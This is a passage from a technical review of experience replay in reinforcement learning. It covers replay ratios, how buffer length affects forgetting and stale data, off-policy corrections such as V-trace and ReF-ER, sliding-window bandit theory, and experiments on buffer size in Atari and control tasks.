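The capacity N, the batch size B and the replay ratio ρ determine three other quantities. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. DQN makes one update every four steps, so its ratio is 0.25.

Once the buffer is full, every new transition pushes out one old one, so each transition stays for N steps. During that time the agent makes ρN updates. Each update draws B of the N stored transitions, so a particular transition comes up B/N times per update on average. Over its whole stay, the expected number of draws is

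ρN × B/N = ρB.

The capacity cancels out, but it does affect a transition's age, which Fedus and colleagues define as the number of gradient updates since the agent collected it. The oldest transition in a full buffer is ρN updates old. The first row below gives DQN's values, and each of the other rows changes one or two of its settings.

| Setting | N | ρ | B | Average draws per transition | Age of the oldest policy (updates) |
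|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 32 | 8 | 250,000 |
| Window ten times as long | 10,000,000 | 0.25 | 32 | 8 | 2,500,000 |
| Same, with a tenth of the updates per step | 10,000,000 | 0.025 | 32 | 0.8 | 250,000 |
| DQN with an update every step | 1,000,000 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 1,000,000 |

A longer window therefore spreads the same eight draws of each transition over a longer period. This keeps old situations in the training data but delays the use of new ones. With DQN's settings, a new transition is first drawn after about 31,250 updates, or 125,000 steps. With a window ten times as long, the delay is about 1.25 million steps.

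Lengthening the window without making its contents older requires a lower replay ratio, as in the third row, where the agent has to collect ten times as much experience for every update. Fedus and colleagues did not test two combinations with very low replay ratios because they required collecting too much data. With uniform sampling, the agent in the third setting would also never use about 45% of its transitions.

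The average transition in DQN's full buffer is 125,000 updates old. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, observe that uniform sampling is therefore biased toward data from outdated policies. But the number of updates is only a rough guide to how much a policy has changed. Fedus and colleagues give the example of an agent that cycles through a small set of policies, where old data may match the agent's current behavior quite well.

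The number of times each transition is drawn also varies around the average of eight. With random draws, the chance that a transition leaves DQN's buffer unused is about e^(−8), or 1 in 3,000. Schaul and colleagues found such transitions in their agents' buffers. Fujita simulated a small buffer with an average of four draws per transition and found that the agent occasionally used one transition more than ten times and another not at all.

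Fujita's solution is to shuffle a list of all the slots, work through it to the end, and then shuffle it again. With DQN's settings, every transition in a full buffer would be drawn seven to nine times. The method raised DQN's final score in nine of ten Atari games, and that of C51, a related algorithm, in eight. Most of the gains were modest, so uneven draws are probably a minor weakness of ordinary replay.

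Replay counts differ further from the average while the buffer is still filling, because each update samples from fewer transitions. If DQN starts its updates at step 50,000, it will draw the first transition about 24 times before overwriting it. It therefore replays the earliest experience, which comes from the least competent policy, about three times as much as usual.

### On-policy training as a window one batch long

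The same arithmetic applies to on-policy methods. A common configuration of PPO collects 2,048 steps, goes through them ten times in batches of 64, and then discards them. That makes 320 updates per 2,048 steps, a replay ratio of about 0.16. Each transition is drawn ρB = 10 times, and no data are ever more than 320 updates old. Fujita notes that repeated passes over the latest batch count as experience replay under a broad definition.

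PPO thus uses each transition slightly more often than DQN does, but it makes all ten draws before it collects new data, whereas DQN spreads its eight over a million steps. PPO also empties its whole window at once, so if the task changes between two batches, the old task's share of the training data drops from 100% to zero at the next round of updates.

### Transitions, episodes and chunks

A window of 100 episodes and a window of 10,000 transitions may hold the same data at one stage of training and very different data at another, because episodes can get longer or shorter as the agent learns. In Lin's grid world, the agent began with 40 units of energy, spent one per move and gained 15 from each of up to 15 pieces of food. An episode lasted at most 40 moves if the agent found no food, but could last up to 250 if it ate well. A window of 100 episodes could therefore hold at most 4,000 transitions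 from an agent that never found food, and up to 25,000 from a skilled one.

If Lin had counted transitions instead, a window of 10,000 would have held at least 250 of the episodes in which the agent ate nothing, but possibly only 40 of the longest ones. Each episode had its own arrangement of food, so the agent's memory would have covered fewer arrangements as it learned to survive.

In other tasks, skill shortens episodes. A parking episode in the experiment by Nolle and colleagues ends when the car parks, crashes or runs out of time. An agent that used to run out of time and now parks quickly will fit more episodes into the same number of transitions, but one that used to crash at once may fit fewer. Counting the window in transitions makes it easy to calculate how many steps ago the oldest data were collected, while counting it in episodes guarantees a certain number of separate attempts.

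Some agents store fixed-length chunks of consecutive transitions because their networks have an internal memory and must train on sequences. Schaul and colleagues note that most of their arguments about replay apply equally to sequences and episodes. The formulas above also hold if N, B and ρ all refer to chunks. A buffer of 20,000 non-overlapping chunks of 50 steps covers a million steps. If each chunk overlaps the next by half, most transitions appear twice and the buffer covers only about 500,000 steps. Self-play systems often measure their windows in whole games.

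The unit also matters when the agent samples from the window. If it picks an episode at random and then picks one transition at random from that episode, a transition in a 10-step episode is ten times as likely to be drawn as one in a 100-step episode. If short episodes are mostly crashes, the agent will train on crashes more often than their share of the data warrants.

### The parking experiment

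Nolle and colleagues' parking experiment allows a comparison between these calculations and an agent's actual forgetting. Besides PPO and Drama (the agent with a world model), they put SAC through the same sequence of four tasks, with 500,000 steps on each. Every 10,000 steps they tested the current policy on 30 episodes of each task. SAC had a replay buffer of one million transitions, which gives the following shares:

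| Training step | Perpendicular | 25° | 50° | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 million | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 million | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.25 million | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1.5 million | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2.0 million | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

PPO and Drama began to forget perpendicular parking at the first switch, but SAC retained it throughout the second task. SAC began to forget it only around step 1.25 million, when perpendicular parking still made up a quarter of the buffer. Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) had already seen PPO forget this way in an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*.

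Nolle and colleagues suggest that the buffer explains the difference. Until step 1.0 million, SAC was in effect training on its first two tasks together. After that, every new transition replaced one from perpendicular parking. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the size of the buffer, and SAC differs from PPO in many other ways. The buffer also filled up at the same step that the third task began, so the 50° spaces might instead have interfered with perpendicular parking more than the 25° spaces did.

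The reversed sequence makes that alternative less likely. In that sequence, the 25° spaces came third. SAC again kept its earlier skills while enough of the old data remained, but PPO and Drama again showed signs of forgetting after the switches. Repeating the experiment with other buffer sizes would be a direct test. With 500,000 slots, perpendicular parking would fall to 25% of the stored data at step 875,000, so SAC should start forgetting during the second task. With two million slots, the buffer would not overwrite anything during the run.

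The interleaved control, which uses a random task in each episode, supports part of the explanation, because any window of reasonable length then always contains all four tasks. Nolle and colleagues take SAC's success there as a sign that a large enough buffer could preserve all four skills. But PPO and Drama also handled the mixed tasks, so the control mainly shows that mixed data are sufficient, whether they come from a buffer or from the environment. It does not show how much old data an agent needs.

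The 25% figure is not a threshold either. The curves average only five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama, so the step at which the decline began is approximate. The transitions left in the buffer at that point also came entirely from the second half of training on perpendicular parking, when the agent was presumably better at it. If that quarter of the buffer had held early, less skilled attempts, it might have protected the skill less.

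Drama's result is harder to explain this way because Drama also has a replay buffer. The agent uses stored sequences to train its world model and as starting points for imagined experience, on which it trains its policy (Wang, Dusparic and colleagues, 2024). The policy never trains directly on the stored transitions, so old data can protect the policy from forgetting only if the agent imagines old situations often and accurately enough.

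Drama's sampling method may have made this less likely. When training the world model, Drama samples each transition with weight e^(−v), where v is the number of times the model has already trained on it. A new transition is therefore about 150 times as likely to be drawn as one already drawn five times. After a change of task, the world model would train almost entirely on the new task until the counts evened out, even with the old task's data still in the buffer. It is a guess that this contributed to Drama's forgetting, and a run with uniform sampling could test it.

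## Outdated data and the choice of window length

A replay window long enough to preserve an old skill also keeps old records in the training data, and some of these may no longer be accurate. The harm they do depends on what has changed since the agent stored them and on how the agent computes training targets from them.

### Three kinds of stale data

Stored experience can become outdated when the policy or the environment changes. If it includes anything the network calculated, such as a value estimate, that part becomes outdated when the network changes.

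A one-step Q-learning target remains valid when the policy changes, because the recorded action would still have the same consequences. In the earlier parking example, the target was 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The 5 is up to date because it is the current network's estimate of the value of the best next action.

An n-step return adds up n observed rewards before using the network's estimate, so it depends on what the old policy did next. Suppose the first reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the old policy reversed in the next state, where the network estimates 3 for reversing and 5 for steering left. If these estimates are accurate, the two-step return will average 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, although the current policy would steer left and could expect 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With accurate estimates, this bias in Q-learning is never upward, because no action the old policy took can be worth more than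 the best one.

Even when its targets are valid, old data can direct training toward the wrong states. Training reduces the average error over the states in the buffer, and Novati and Koumoutsakos (2018) point out in *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay* that these states become less and less similar to those the current policy visits. Reducing the average error may then do little for the agent's current performance. But training on states the agent no longer visits also protects its old skills, so the mismatch is a drawback only if the agent will not need those skills again.

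A change in the environment is more serious because the recorded reward or next state may be wrong. This biases every method that trains on the record, including one-step Q-learning and world models.

Some agents also store the results of their own calculations, such as value estimates, the results of a search through possible moves, or the internal state of a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The agent can recompute them with its current network, but this takes extra computation. Novati and Koumoutsakos's algorithm V-RACER stores a value target for each step and corrects it only when a training batch includes a later step of the same episode. They found that the targets changed little between corrections, even with large buffers, and that using old ones had no evident effect on performance. They suggest this may be because their method makes the policy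 change gradually, so the result may not hold for other agents.

| What has changed | One-step Q-learning target | Uncorrected n-step return | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | Still valid | Depends on the old policy's later actions | Reweight or reject the data |
| The environment | Wrong reward or next state | Wrong rewards or states | Discard the affected records |
| The network, since the agent stored its output | Wrong only if it uses the stored output | Wrong only if it uses the stored output | Recompute the output |

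### How long an old reward misleads the agent

Suppose an agent with a full buffer of N = 1,000,000 transitions has learned that a certain action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The reward then drops to 0. If the agent keeps taking the action at the same rate, after k steps a fraction k/N of its records of that action have the new reward and the rest have the old one.

These records give the network conflicting targets for the same state and action. The output with the smallest squared error is their average,

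(1 − k/N) × 1 + (k/N) × 0 = 1 − k/N,

which equals the share of old data. If another action is worth 0.6, the agent will rate it higher only after 400,000 steps, or about 7.4 hours of play at the speed of DQN on Atari. If the other action is worth only 0.1, the switch takes 900,000 steps. A buffer of 100,000 transitions would shorten both delays by a factor of ten.

If the agent stops trying the action, the estimate does not improve at all. The buffer then holds only wrong records of the action until the last one leaves after a million steps, and after that it holds none. In longer tasks, bootstrapping also spreads the error to the states that lead to the action.

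Bagus and Gepperth describe the same delay in general terms, explaining that an agent with replay reacts late to a change because new samples take a while to make up a significant part of the buffer.

### Correcting for an old policy

The standard correction for data from an old policy is to give each recorded action an importance weight, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy steered left 20% of the time and right 80%, while the current policy steers left 80% of the time and right 20%. Each stored left turn gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each right turn gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Left turns then make up 0.2 × 4 = 80% of the weighted data, as they would under the current policy.

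The weights multiply over a sequence of actions. If the two policies differ this much at every step, ten left turns in a row get a weight of 4^10, or about a million, but the old policy would turn left ten times in a row only about once in ten million attempts. The ten-step weight averages 1 but has a variance of about 130,000, so an estimate from a realistic amount of data could be far off.

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, limit this variance by truncating the weights. In their system, many actors collect trajectories while a central learner updates the network, so the actors' policy is often several updates behind. Their method, V-trace, calculates a target for the value of state x_s from the n steps that follow it:

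v_s = V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) (c_s ⋯ c_(t−1)) ρ_t [r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t)].

The sum runs from t = s to t = s + n − 1. The expression in square brackets is the error in the value estimate at step t. The importance weights ρ_t = min(ρ̄, w_t) and c_t = min(c̄, w_t) are capped versions of w_t, the full weight at step t. For t = s, the product of the c terms is 1.

The limit c̄ controls how strongly later errors affect earlier states, which changes the speed of learning but not the values the method eventually learns. The limit ρ̄ does change those values, because V-trace learns the values of a policy whose action probabilities are proportional to the smaller of ρ̄ × (old probability) and the current probability. In the steering example with ρ̄ = 1, this minimum is 0.2 for both turns, so V-trace evaluates a policy that steers left half the time. With ρ̄ at 4 or above, it would evaluate the current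 policy exactly, but with more variance. Espeholt and colleagues tried limits of 1, 10 and 100 for ρ̄, and 1 worked best despite the bias it introduces.

To test the correction on older data, they drew half of each training batch from a replay buffer. The scores below are average final returns on five 3D tasks:

| Task | Uncorrected | Uncorrected, with replay | V-trace | V-trace, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
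| Water maze | 40.3 | 35.0 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| Keys and doors | 29.1 | 21.1 | 32.9 | 35.8 |
| Laser tag | 5.0 | 2.8 | 31.3 | 34.5 |
| Finding goals | 94.9 | 85.0 | 229.2 | 250.8 |
| Collecting fruit | 16.1 | 11.2 | 43.8 | 46.9 |

On every task, replay lowered the uncorrected agent's return and raised the V-trace agent's. Each score averages only the best three of 24 hyperparameter settings, so the small gains from replay are less certain than the large gap between the methods. Rolnick and colleagues also use V-trace in CLEAR.

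Novati and Koumoutsakos's method, ReF-ER (Remember and Forget Experience Replay), skips the usual gradients from transitions that are too far from the current policy. A transition is "near-policy" if its importance weight is between 1/c and c, and "far-policy" otherwise. The threshold c starts at 5 and shrinks toward 1 during training. ReF-ER also adds a penalty that pulls the current policy toward the stored behavior. It strengthens the penalty when more than 10% of the buffer is far-policy and weakens it otherwise.

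Skipping the far-policy data without the penalty gave poor results, especially in tasks with many action dimensions. The simulated humanoid has 17. If the policy's probability density changes by a factor of only 1.1 in each, the overall weight changes by 1.1^17, or about 5.05, which exceeds the initial limit. Many gradients then become zero.

With both rules, ReF-ER improved most results for three algorithms on simulated robot control, although one of them, DDPG, learned two of the tasks faster with ordinary replay. Even NAF, a form of Q-learning with one-step targets, benefited. Novati and Koumoutsakos think this is because NAF's simple formula for action values fits well only near the best action, so training on distant actions, even with valid targets, worsens the fit near the best one.

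Under ReF-ER, a long window also has a different drawback, which is that the policy changes more slowly. A longer buffer contains older behavior, and the penalty has to keep the current policy close to all of it. But a buffer that is too short may not cover enough of the environment for accurate gradients.

It is unclear how well ReF-ER would protect old skills. If the policy has drifted on an old task, most of that task's records may become far-policy, and the agent will stop learning values from them. But the penalty still applies to these records and might preserve the old behavior.

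None of these corrections help when the environment has changed. An importance weight compares only the probabilities of actions, so a transition can have a weight of 1 and still contain a reward that the agent can no longer get.

### The best window for a drifting quantity

When the environment drifts, the best window length balances noise against lag. Suppose an agent estimates an action's average reward from its W most recent observations. Each observation has random noise with standard deviation σ, and the true average moves by δ per step in one direction. The random error of the estimate is about σ/√W. The observations are about W/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the truth by about δW/2. The total error is roughly

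σ/√W + δW/2.

A longer window reduces the random error and increases the lag. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ/W^(3/2) = δ, so the best length is

W = (σ/δ)^(2/3).

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, this is 1,000^(2/3) = 100 observations. A window ten times shorter or longer is much worse:

| Window length | Random error | Lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.005 | 0.321 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
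| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.500 | 0.532 |

If the drift were ten times slower, the best window would be only about 4.6 times as long. Minimizing the sum of the two squared errors, rather than the sum of the errors, gives a best length of 126 instead of 100, but the exponent stays the same.

By this formula, a window of a million observations would suit a single quantity only if that quantity drifted by a billionth of σ per step. But a replay buffer has to cover many situations. If K quantities share the window equally, each gets W/K observations. The random error becomes σ√(K/W), and the best length becomes K^(1/3) × (σ/δ)^(2/3). A thousand quantities would therefore need a window ten times as long as a single quantity would.

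### Sliding windows in bandits and decision processes

Researchers have proved more formal versions of this trade-off for bandit problems. In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown, and there are no states to move between. The agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the arm that is best at the time.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) analyzes arms whose average rewards may change by a total of V over T steps. One of its algorithms shrinks the weight of each past reward by a constant factor per step, which works like a window without a sharp cutoff. For K arms, the paper sets the effective window length to K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3). Since V/T is the average drift per step, this matches the simple formula above with σ = 1.

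Abrupt changes lead to a different formula. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied arms whose averages stay constant except for sudden jumps at unknown times. Their agent uses only its last τ plays. It picks the arm with the highest recent average plus a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for arms it has rarely tried within the window. They show that the expected number of times the agent plays a given arm when that arm is not the best is at most

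C × T log τ / τ + τΥ + log² τ,

where Υ is the number of jumps and C depends mainly on the size of the gaps between the arms. The first term falls as the window gets longer, because an agent that forgets quickly has to keep retesting bad arms. The second term rises, because the agent may choose wrongly for up to τ steps after each jump.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of τ = 2√(T log T / Υ). With T = 10,000 plays and Υ = 2 jumps, this gives about 430 plays. The regret then grows at most in proportion to √(ΥT log T). They also show that no method can guarantee regret growing more slowly than √T, so for a fixed number of jumps this window is close to the best possible.

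If jumps keep occurring at a steady rate, the best window does not depend on how long the agent runs. For one jump per 1,000 steps, the formula for the best window gives about 166 plays, far less than the average time between jumps. If there are no jumps, keeping all the data is best, although the results are less simple in experiments with deep networks on fixed tasks.

In one of their simulations, the third of three arms gave a reward 40% of the time, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when it gave one 90% of the time. The best of the other arms gave a reward 50% of the time throughout. An agent that used its whole history switched to the third arm quickly, because it had tried that arm too rarely to have a reliable estimate of its reward rate. But after step 5,000, it took a very long time to switch back. The agent with a sliding window responded quickly to both changes.

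Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu extended the approach from bandits to full decision processes in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their algorithm estimates rewards and transition probabilities from a sliding window. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most proportional to B^(1/4) × T^(3/4), where B is the total change in the rewards and transition probabilities over T steps. The bound also grows with the number of states (to the power 2/3), the number of actions (to the power 1/2) and how long it can take to travel between states. The bound on average regret per step is proportional to the fourth root of B/T, the average drift per step. The drift would therefore have to be 16 times slower to halve this bound, compared with eight times slower to halve the error in the simple estimate above.

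In Markov decision processes, unlike in bandits, records from different times can combine into a model in which some states seem extremely hard to reach, even if they never were. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) addresses this with an algorithm that makes the agent more optimistic than usual about which transitions are possible. Choosing the right window for this algorithm still requires knowing the amount of drift in advance. A second algorithm in the paper removes this requirement by adjusting the settings of the first during the run, with the same bound on regret.

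A deep network probably needs a longer replay window than these results suggest. The results apply to agents that keep a separate estimate for each arm or state, so discarding a record only makes an estimate somewhat less precise. In a neural network, training on other data can also damage the skill that the discarded record helped preserve, and the formulas do not account for this damage.

### When old conditions return

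The theory also measures only how well the agent does under current conditions, so it ignores any benefit of remembering conditions that will return. A window can help with those only if it is longer than their absence. Suppose the perpendicular spaces in the experiment by Nolle and colleagues returned after the three other tasks, an absence of 1.5 million steps. A buffer of one million transitions would contain no perpendicular parking, while a buffer of two million would still hold all 500,000 steps of it, a quarter of the buffer's contents.

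This works for parking because the four tasks do not contradict each other. When recurring conditions do conflict, a longer window can make performance worse. Suppose the first action's reward in the earlier example alternates between 1 and 0 every 500,000 steps, and the agent cannot observe which applies. A buffer of one million transitions then always contains equal amounts of both, so the estimate stays at 0.5. The agent always prefers the alternative worth 0.6, even while the first action gives a reward of 1.

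With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, the agent would need 40,000 steps to react to each drop and 60,000 steps to react to each rise. Ignoring the reward lost while trying the other action, it would average about 0.75 per step, compared with 0.6 for the long buffer and 0.8 for an agent that switched instantly. The short window does better here, but the agent has to relearn the same two situations each time they return.

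*Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task called ChooseBox, in which the agent has to pick the correct one of two boxes. The correct box changes every 500,000 steps, but the agent's observations look exactly the same before and after. Picking the correct box gives a reward between 1 and 10, depending on speed, and picking the wrong one gives an equal penalty. DQN, with a buffer of one million transitions, had an average return of only 0.7. PPO, which keeps no old data, averaged 0.1, so outdated data were not the only difficulty.

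### Local changes

Often only part of an environment changes. There may then be no single window length that works, because a long window keeps outdated records from the changed part and a short one discards valid records from the rest.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, tested this with a two-phase experiment. The environment has two goals, with rewards of 4 and 2. In the first phase, the agent trains throughout the environment and learns to head mostly for the first goal. In the second phase, the first goal's reward drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that goal, which it cannot leave. The researchers then test it from starting points outside the zone as well. To do well, the agent has to learn the new reward while remembering the rest of the environment, including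 the second goal, which it no longer visits.

One experiment used DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model, on a simulated robot arm. With a large first-in, first-out buffer, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 for the goal whose reward had changed, measured at the end of the second phase. This is halfway between the old and new rewards, which is what a network would predict if it averaged equal numbers of old and new records. With a small buffer, the model correctly predicted about 1 but had completely forgotten the reward for the other goal.

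When a new transition arrives, the LoFo (local forgetting) buffer looks for stored transitions that started from similar states. If there are already enough of them, it removes the oldest, even if the buffer holds older ones from other parts of the state space. In effect, each neighborhood of similar states has its own short window, which moves forward only when the agent visits that neighborhood.

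Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues use a separate network to judge which states are similar. They first train it on data collected while the agent acts at random. The network represents each state as a list of numbers. Training brings the lists for consecutive states closer together and pushes those for randomly chosen states apart. The researchers then freeze the network and use the distance between two lists as the distance between the states.

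In a small grid world with 256 states, LoFo kept 100 transitions per state, or 25,600 in total. After a reward changed, 100 visits to a state were enough to replace all its outdated records. An agent with this buffer adapted and came close to the best possible return, while agents with ordinary buffers of between 25,600 and 1.8 million transitions did not. LoFo also worked in a version of Mountain Car, where it stored about 30,000 transitions. An ordinary buffer of 4.5 million transitions failed there, as did a buffer with a random sample of all past experience. DreamerV2 and a related agent, PlaNet, also adapted when they used a version of LoFo designed for sequences.

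In the grid world, the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best return for a while and then got worse. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues explain that at first new rewards outnumbered old ones while some valid records remained, and that the buffer later discarded those records. This can explain the decline with 900,000 slots, but the buffer with 1.8 million slots could hold every transition from the run. Its decline is more likely due to dilution, because by the end only a sixth of its records came from the first phase.

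LoFo was tested only on changes in reward, in environments that the agent could explore by acting at random. If the transitions between states also changed, the distances would need updating. LoFo also cannot detect a change in a place the agent does not visit, so it will keep outdated records of that place indefinitely.

### Deliberately forgetting old values

Störck and colleagues designed their method for the opposite case, in which the whole environment may keep drifting and past conditions may never return. They point out that outdated information is stored in the network's weights as well as in the buffer, so an agent can go on using it after the old records are gone. Their method, space-sampled value decay, picks states at random from the whole range of possible states and pulls their values toward a fixed baseline b:

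Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + ηb.

With a decay rate η of 0.015, an estimate that gets no other updates moves halfway to the baseline in about 46 of these steps. Ordinary training keeps restoring the values of states in the training data, so the decay mainly affects states the agent has stopped visiting. In a deep network, the rule becomes an extra term in the loss.

Störck and colleagues also derive when forgetting is worthwhile. Suppose an estimate had an error of ε when the agent last updated it, and the true value can change by at most Δ per step. After τ steps, the estimate could be wrong by as much as ε + Δτ. Forgetting gives a lower error bound once this exceeds the distance between the true value and the baseline. If ε is 0.5, Δ is 0.001 and the baseline is off by 3, that happens after 2,500 steps. The agent does not know these values in practice, so Störck and colleagues use gradual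 decay as a compromise.

They tested the method on six changing environments, adding it to DQN or SAC, with ten runs on each. The figures below are average returns over the whole of training:

| Environment | DQN or SAC | With value decay | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 98.9 | 394.3 | 475.5 |
| ChooseBox | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Inverted pendulum | 945.0 | 984.1 | 860.1 |
| Mountain Car | −187.3 | −177.3 | −147.8 |
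| Lunar lander, continuous actions | −25.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Lunar lander, discrete actions | −280.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |

Value decay improved on the original algorithm in all six environments and had the best average rank of the methods tested, but its lead was not statistically significant. PPO ranked close behind and scored higher than value decay in four of the six environments, though in one of those by only 0.1. Discarding old data after every batch, as PPO does, was therefore about as effective overall.

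Removing outdated information also probably does not explain all of the improvement. When Störck and colleagues repeated the experiment without drift, value decay still helped everywhere except in ChooseBox, where it made no difference. In Mountain Car with drift, the engine would have lost only about 0.3% of its power over the 10,000 steps in DQN's buffer. The stored data were therefore almost up to date, yet DQN's value estimates rose far above any return the agent could have achieved. Value decay kept the estimates much lower, so its main benefit here was probably preventing runaway overestimation.

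Value decay requires generating plausible random states, which is easy for a few joint angles but hard for camera images. It also erases what an agent would need if old conditions returned. LoFo assumes that places the agent has not visited recently are unchanged, whereas value decay treats the agent's value estimates for them as increasingly unreliable. In Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' experiment, the unvisited goal kept its value, but an agent with value decay would probably have forgotten it.

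## Experiments on buffer length when the task stays the same

In experiments on fixed tasks, lengthening the buffer has had effects ranging from large gains to complete failure. The argument for a long buffer is that old transitions still give one-step Q-learning valid targets if the environment's rewards and rules never change.

### Small tasks

In *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, Zhang and Sutton (2017) trained Q-learning agents with buffers holding between 100 and 1,000,000 transitions. The agents had to find the shortest route through a grid world with walls, land a spacecraft in the simulation Lunar Lander, or play the Atari game Pong. At every step, the agents drew 10 stored transitions and made an update.

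In the grid world, agents that stored their values in a table learned fastest and performed best with a buffer of 100 slots. Learning slowed as the buffer size was increased to 100,000. It sped up again with a million slots, but the runs lasted fewer than a million steps, so that buffer never discarded anything.

A neural network gave very different results on the same grid. Networks trained with a buffer of 100 transitions, or only on the newest transition, learned nothing. With a buffer of 10,000, the network learned quickly, but with 100,000 or more it failed to find the best route.

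This contrast is useful because a table has no gradient interference. Zhang and Sutton think the network failed with a small buffer because it overfitted to recent transitions and forgot what it had learned from earlier ones. This is plausible, but they did not measure forgetting. The highly correlated batches may also have prevented the network from learning the task in the first place.

In Lunar Lander, the network did best with a buffer of 1,000. The agent without a buffer did almost as well, while agents with buffers of 100,000 or more failed to solve the task. The results in Pong resembled those of the network in the grid world. The best buffer length therefore differed about tenfold between two small tasks, even though the basic algorithm was the same.

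### Delay and combined experience replay

Zhang and Sutton attribute the harm from large buffers to the delay before the agent uses new data. If an agent draws one transition per step from a full buffer of m, the chance that it draws a particular new transition within k steps is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k,

because (1 − 1/m)^k is the chance of missing it k times in a row. With k = 100, this is 63% for a buffer of 100 but only 0.1% for a buffer of 100,000. Zhang and Sutton's agents drew ten transitions per step, so they reached these probabilities after about 10 steps. The delay also affects the data an agent collects, because it keeps following its old policy until it has learned from a new discovery.

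Their remedy, combined experience replay, puts the newest transition in every batch. In these experiments, the other nine transitions in each batch were drawn at random from the buffer. Prioritized replay also favors new transitions but does not guarantee that the agent uses them immediately.

With this change, the table-based agents learned at similar speeds whatever the buffer size, though slightly faster with large buffers. The change also helped the networks with large buffers in the grid world and Lunar Lander. The other nine transitions in each batch were as old as before, so much of the harm in these tasks probably came from using new data too late rather than from using old data. The change made little difference in Pong, however. Zhang and Sutton describe the method as a workaround.

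### A mathematical model of buffer length

In *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zou (2017) used differential equations to study how buffer length affects learning. In their simplest game, an agent starts at position −5 on a line and moves 0.01 per step toward higher rewards. The reward is a linear function of position, and the agent has to learn the function's slope and intercept.

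If the agent already knows the intercept, its error in the slope shrinks at a rate proportional to the average squared position in the buffer. After 500 steps the agent is at 0, where the newest transition provides no information about the slope. The last 500 transitions have an average squared position of about 8.3, so a long buffer helps. After 1,000 steps the agent is at 5, and the newest transition has a squared position of 25. The average over the last 500 is still about 8.3, so the same buffer now slows learning. If the agent instead knows the slope and must learn the intercept, buffer length makes no difference.

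When both are unknown, a short buffer can make the agent overshoot, that is, adjust some weights in the wrong direction. With batches of 10, a buffer of about 250 gave the lowest final error, but with batches of 40, a larger buffer was always better. The best buffer length can therefore depend on the batch size, even for a two-weight model that can represent the rewards exactly.

Liu and Zou also tested DQN on three standard control problems. In CartPole, keeping all 40,000 transitions worked best. In Mountain Car, a buffer of 50,000 beat both 20,000 and 150,000. In Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-part pendulum, relatively small buffers did better.

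They then let the agent adjust the length itself. Every 20 steps, it checked its prediction errors on the oldest stored transitions. If those errors had grown, which is a sign of forgetting, it lengthened the buffer to keep data longer. Otherwise, it usually shortened the buffer. Depending on the task and the starting length, between 62% and 100% of the adaptive runs beat the average result with a fixed buffer. Zhang and Sutton caution that these experiments did not properly handle episodes that ended because time ran out.

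### Separating capacity from age on Atari

At a fixed replay ratio (updates per environment step), a larger buffer also contains older data. Fedus and colleagues varied buffer size and data age separately. They trained Rainbow on 14 Atari games, with three runs per game and the same number of gradient updates in every setting. The table gives the median change in performance compared with standard Rainbow, which has a buffer of one million transitions and whose oldest data comes from a policy 250,000 updates old. The replay ratio is in parentheses.

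| Age of the oldest policy | Capacity 100,000 | 316,228 | 1,000,000 | 3,162,278 | 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500,000 updates | −78.1% (25) | −73.9% (7.9) | −56.8% (2.5) | −16.7% (0.79) | +28.7% (0.25) |
| 250,000 updates | −70.0% (2.5) | −57.4% (0.79) | 0% (0.25) | +13.0% (0.079) | +18.3% (0.025) |
| 25,000 updates | −31.9% (0.25) | +12.4% (0.079) | +16.9% (0.025) | Not run | Not run |

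Performance improves as capacity grows in each of these rows, and as the data become newer in each column except the last. When the oldest policy was 25 million updates old, performance was at least 54% worse than standard Rainbow's at every capacity.

However, the amount of experience also varies across the table. Because the number of updates is fixed, an agent with a replay ratio of 0.025 collects ten times as much experience as standard Rainbow, while one with a ratio of 2.5 collects a tenth as much. Some of the apparent benefit of larger buffers and newer data may come from having more data.

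Comparing settings with the same replay ratio avoids this problem. At the standard ratio of 0.25, performance rises from −31.9% to 0% to +28.7% as the buffer grows from 100,000 to 10 million. But at a ratio of 0.079, a tenfold increase in capacity only improves performance from +12.4% to +13.0%, and at 0.025 only from +16.9% to +18.3%. Buffer length therefore seems to matter less when the agent collects more new experience per update.

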